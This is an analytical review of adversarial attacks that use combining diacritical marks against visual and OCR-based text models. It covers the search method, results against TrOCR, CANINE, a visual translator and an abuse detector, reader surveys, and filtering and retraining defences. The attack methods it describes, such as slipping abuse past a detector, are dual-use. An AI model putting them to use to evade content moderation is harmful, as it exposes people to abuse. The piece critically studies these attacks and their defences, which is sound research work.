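In the *Bad Characters* tests, this defence stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. The remaining homoglyphs probably got through because they look slightly different from the originals. The defence also lowered the translation score for ordinary text by 6.2%, because OCR makes mistakes. A visual text model takes the image itself as input, so it doesn't need OCR.

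Boucher, Blessing and colleagues attack both designs with combining marks in *When Vision Fails* (2023). For example, storing U+0302 after an "a" puts a circumflex on the letter. The defence guarantees only that text that looks the same is treated the same, and a combining mark changes how the text looks. Unlike in most attacks on image software, the attacker can't alter individual pixels, but can choose from many small marks and put them on any letter. Readers can see the marks, which is a disadvantage for the attacker.

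### The search for harmful marks

The group used 73 marks, all supported by the font Arial Unicode MS. They produced 500 altered texts for each perturbation budget from zero to five marks per text. They used differential evolution, as in *Bad Characters*. In a candidate's list of changes, a negative position meant leaving that mark out, so a candidate could contain fewer marks than the budget allowed.

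The reader survey included the sentence "The tub leaked water", which has 20 characters. Any of the 73 marks can follow any character, so there are 20 × 73 = 1,460 ways to place a single mark. Five marks chosen one after another can be placed in 1,460⁵ ways, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁵. Many of these differ only in the order in which the marks were chosen, and dividing by the 120 possible orders leaves about 55 trillion.

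The search covered a tiny part of this space. It kept a population of 32 candidates for ten rounds, so it tried only about 320 new ones after the random starting set. Harmful placements must be fairly common if such a short search can find them. Boucher and colleagues don't report how much damage five randomly placed marks would do, so it's unclear how much the search contributed.

This is a black-box attack, but it needs a score to optimise. For translation, the search minimised chrF, which measures shared character sequences. For the abusive-comment detector, it minimised the probability assigned to the correct label, and some services don't reveal such probabilities.

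### Results with five marks

These are the average scores in the 2023 preprint:

| System | Task | Measure | No marks | Five marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR (Microsoft) | Reading printed text | Character errors | 0 | 12 |
| TrOCR, then Facebook's translator | English to French | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| TrOCR, then IBM's detector | Finding abusive comments | Accuracy | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| Visual translator | German to English | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |
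| CANINE (Google) | Answering questions | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 |

TrOCR's errors are counted in single-character edits. As the number of marks rose, its output moved further from both the original sentence and the marked one, so TrOCR was misreading letters rather than simply ignoring the marks or recognising them. Five marks caused 12 errors on average, more than two per mark.

These errors spread to the next program. A single wrong letter can turn a word into a different word or nonsense, and the translator has no access to the original. A chrF score of 24 probably means little of the translation survived, because even unrelated texts score above zero.

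Two marks were enough to push the abuse detector's accuracy below 50%. Accuracy could fall below chance because the attack searched for marks that caused errors on both abusive and harmless text. With marks added, the detector missed insults but also flagged "Pic of the day Wednesday" as abusive. Someone posting abuse cares only about the missed insults, and the combined accuracy doesn't show how often insults got through.

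The paper's abstract describes the targets as production models, but the group ran all of them on its own computers, so the results don't cover any extra filtering a live service might apply. Google published CANINE, but the question-answering version in the test came from a Hugging Face user.

### Which of the models read images

CANINE takes code points as input, rather than images, and learns a representation for them without a fixed dictionary of words. A combining mark adds an extra number to that input, much as an invisible character does, so CANINE's result can't show whether visual defences work.

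Its fall to 5.0 may also exaggerate the damage. In this task, the model copies its answer from a passage, and F1 measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one. If the attack put marks inside the correct answer, the model could select the right words and still get no credit for them. Boucher and colleagues don't say whether they altered the passage, the question or both.

The visual translator takes images as input, but it may not be a vision transformer (ViT), the type of model named in the paper's title. A ViT normally cuts an image into small squares and processes them as a sequence. The translator that Salesky, Etter and Post (2021) describe in *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* instead draws the sentence as one long strip and cuts it into overlapping slices, each as tall as the strip. In the main version, a convolutional layer, which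 detects local patterns of pixels, turns each slice into a list of numbers for an ordinary translation model.

Salesky and colleagues compare only the version without this layer to a ViT, and even that version uses the tall slices. Boucher and colleagues don't say which version they attacked. Their result still shows that a visual translator can fail, but TrOCR is better evidence about ViTs because it uses one to process the image.

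The visual translator had done well in its creators' own tests. When they replaced Russian letters with Latin lookalikes wherever possible, its BLEU score (out of 100) fell only from 25.0 to 22.0. A comparable model that read code points fell from 25.4 to 1.6. When they added the usual vowel marks to every Arabic word, the visual translator's score fell from 31.6 to 25.2 and the other model's from 32.1 to 1.7.

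These results are compatible with the attack's success, because a model can handle ordinary variation well and still fail on the worst cases. Arabic vowel marks go where the spelling requires them, while the attacker chose marks for the damage they did.

### What 194 readers could understand

The attack is useful only if people can still read the text. Boucher and colleagues surveyed 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and discarded six identical low-quality responses. The remaining 194 people had at least a US high-school education. The survey's advertisement didn't mention accents or unusual marks.

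The first task was to retype short sentences without the marks. Between 93.3% and 97.9% of people got each sentence right, ignoring small differences in punctuation or capitals. The questionnaire contained five sentences, but the paper gives this range for "three example sentences" and doesn't explain the difference.

In the second task, people saw 12 marked sentences and ticked the ones they considered toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. For the six harmless sentences, between 98.5% and 99.5% of answers were correct, but this is weak evidence that people could read them because an unticked box counted as correct. The six toxic sentences provide better evidence, and their scores ranged from 80.4% to 97.9%. The lowest score was for "this band sucks anyways", which some people may have been able to read but not considered toxic.

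Half of the 12 sentences had fooled the detector behind TrOCR. People averaged 97.0% on those and 94.8% on the other half, so the marks that confused the software were no harder for people. However, the group hand-picked short sentences with fairly mild language. This could make the test too easy, although five marks also take up a larger share of a short sentence.

Apparently no group saw the same sentences without marks. Some people typed "John laid the ball" instead of "John lay the ball", which they might have done anyway because the original is odd English. Others typed "tube" for "tub", which looks more like an effect of the marks. At most 6.7% of people got any of the reported sentences wrong, so the missing comparison doesn't undermine the claim that most people could read them, but it does weaken the stronger claim that the marks had no effect on comprehension.

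*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) had earlier found a similar result. It replaced letters with visually similar ones, which affected people only mildly or not at all, while language models did much worse.

These results don't show that readers would overlook the marks, since survey participants were instructed to leave them out when retyping the sentences. Visible marks hardly matter to someone posting an insult, since the target can still read it, but they would be a serious problem in the search-engine attack, where a drug name covered in accents might make the victim suspicious.

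### Deleting the marks

Boucher and colleagues recommend deleting every code point from U+0300 to U+036F before drawing the text, and state that this "fully mitigates" the attack. All 73 marks in the experiments fall in this range, so this would have stopped the attack they tested, but an attacker who knew about the filter would have other options.

The simplest way around the filter is to use other marks. The paper counts 256 combining marks in five blocks of Unicode, and the filter covers only the first block, which has 112. That leaves 144, plus marks in blocks for particular scripts, such as Hebrew and Arabic. The font limits which of these an attacker can use, but a missing mark may appear as a box, which also changes the image. A filter could instead delete every character that Unicode classes as a nonspacing mark, but that would also remove vowel signs that Hindi and Thai need.

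The filter also misses accented letters that have their own code points. It removes the accent from an é written as an e followed by a combining mark, but not from an é written as the single code point U+00E9. An attacker using only these letters would have fewer combinations to choose from, and nobody has shown whether they would be enough for the attack to work.

This gap also means that two texts that look identical can have different meanings for the model, which is the problem that reading images was supposed to solve. The German word "schön" ("beautiful") looks the same in both forms, but after filtering, the single-code-point version is still "schön" while the other becomes "schon" ("already").

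Splitting every accented letter into a base letter and marks before filtering would make the two forms match, but both would become "schon". It also wouldn't catch every altered letter. The opinion piece *Døñ’t Tòůčḥ Mý Dïąçŗıtīcs* (Gorman and Pinter, 2025) uses case studies to show the harm from deleting diacritics or encoding them inconsistently. Splitting and filtering its title gives "Døn't Touch My Diacrıtics", which keeps the ø and the dotless ı because Unicode treats them as separate letters.

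Combining the marks and letters first, then deleting any marks left over, would preserve "schön", but it would also preserve an attacker's ö. And it would damage text in languages that use letters with no single Unicode code point, such as Yoruba's ẹ́, which has a dot below and a tone mark above.

Boucher and colleagues recognise that some languages need these marks and recommend deleting them only where this wouldn't hurt the model's performance. Deletion is reasonable for an English abuse filter, which can remove the marks from its own copy and leave the published comment unchanged. The harm elsewhere is harder to judge. Cohen and Pinter note a lack of systematic measurements of how diacritics affect language technology across scripts, and propose a way to measure this.

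### Printed pages

Boucher and colleagues suggest that a legal team could add marks to documents before printing them for the other side. OCR would misread the scanned pages, and the opposing lawyers couldn't search them properly. The filter couldn't remove the marks, because a scan contains only pixels and no code points.

Nobody tested this scenario with a printer and scanner, and pages full of stray accents would probably lead to complaints. An attacker who controls the image has less conspicuous options. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) describes small changes to images of printed text that caused OCR to replace chosen words with their opposites. Beerens and Higham, in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, developed attacks on TrOCR itself, including targeted ones.

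### Training on marked text

Where deleting marks would do too much damage, Boucher and colleagues suggest adversarial training, which adds attacked examples and their correct answers to the training data. A model on Hugging Face, *Improving TrOCR Robustness under Unicode Diacritic Obfuscation*, applies this to TrOCR, training it to recover text obscured by combining marks as a defence for hate-speech filters. A convincing test would run the search again on the retrained model, since an attacker could look for marks that still work.

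Training a model to ignore marks can also make it ignore ones that change the meaning, such as the umlaut in "schön". Boucher and colleagues also warn that the model could learn to recognise letters too distorted for people to decipher. An attacker could then hide words in what looks like a scribble to people but is still readable by the software.

Alternatively, a language model like the one Cooper and colleagues used to repair homoglyphs could judge from context whether "schön" or "schon" fits, though it might sometimes choose wrongly.

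### Newer image-reading models

TrOCR dates from 2021, and many current systems read whole pages with large models that handle both images and text. Nguyen, Tran and Huynh (2025), in *Legibility vs. Extractability*, tried to stop students from giving screenshots of restricted material to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini. Special fonts, interfering lines and colour changes had little effect on the models. Only a blur that followed the cursor greatly reduced the models' accuracy while leaving the text readable to people.

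This suggests that current models handle visual clutter better than TrOCR did, and stray accents are a kind of clutter. But Nguyen and colleagues designed general obstacles, while the Cambridge attack searched for the most disruptive marks for each sentence.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, did search for attacks on a newer model, DeepSeek-OCR, but they changed pixels instead of adding marks. They could see only the text that the model returned. In each round, they tested four random patterns of tiny pixel changes, adding and subtracting each one, and used the results to decide how to alter the image. They allowed up to 181 queries per page.

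The attack succeeded on none of the nine pages in the main trial. An attack counted as a success only if the similarity between the new output and the original fell to 0.05 or less, where 1 means identical, so an attack could cause many serious errors and still count as a failure. With only nine pages, the result is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 28%.

On one demonstration page, which Sun and colleagues left out of the trial, the model repeated the same passage, its output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters, and the similarity fell to 0.057. The attack never inserted a phrase of the attacker's choice. It seems much easier to make this model produce nonsense than to control what it reads.

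Even without an attacker, OCR is a poor general defence for software that handles many languages. *GlotOCR Bench*, by Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, tested OCR models on more than 100 scripts. Most models worked well on fewer than ten, and the best on fewer than thirty. On unfamiliar scripts they often returned noise or similar-looking characters that weren't in the image. A service that ran all its input through one of these models would garble ordinary messages in most of the scripts tested, a far greater loss than the 6.2% in the original translation test.
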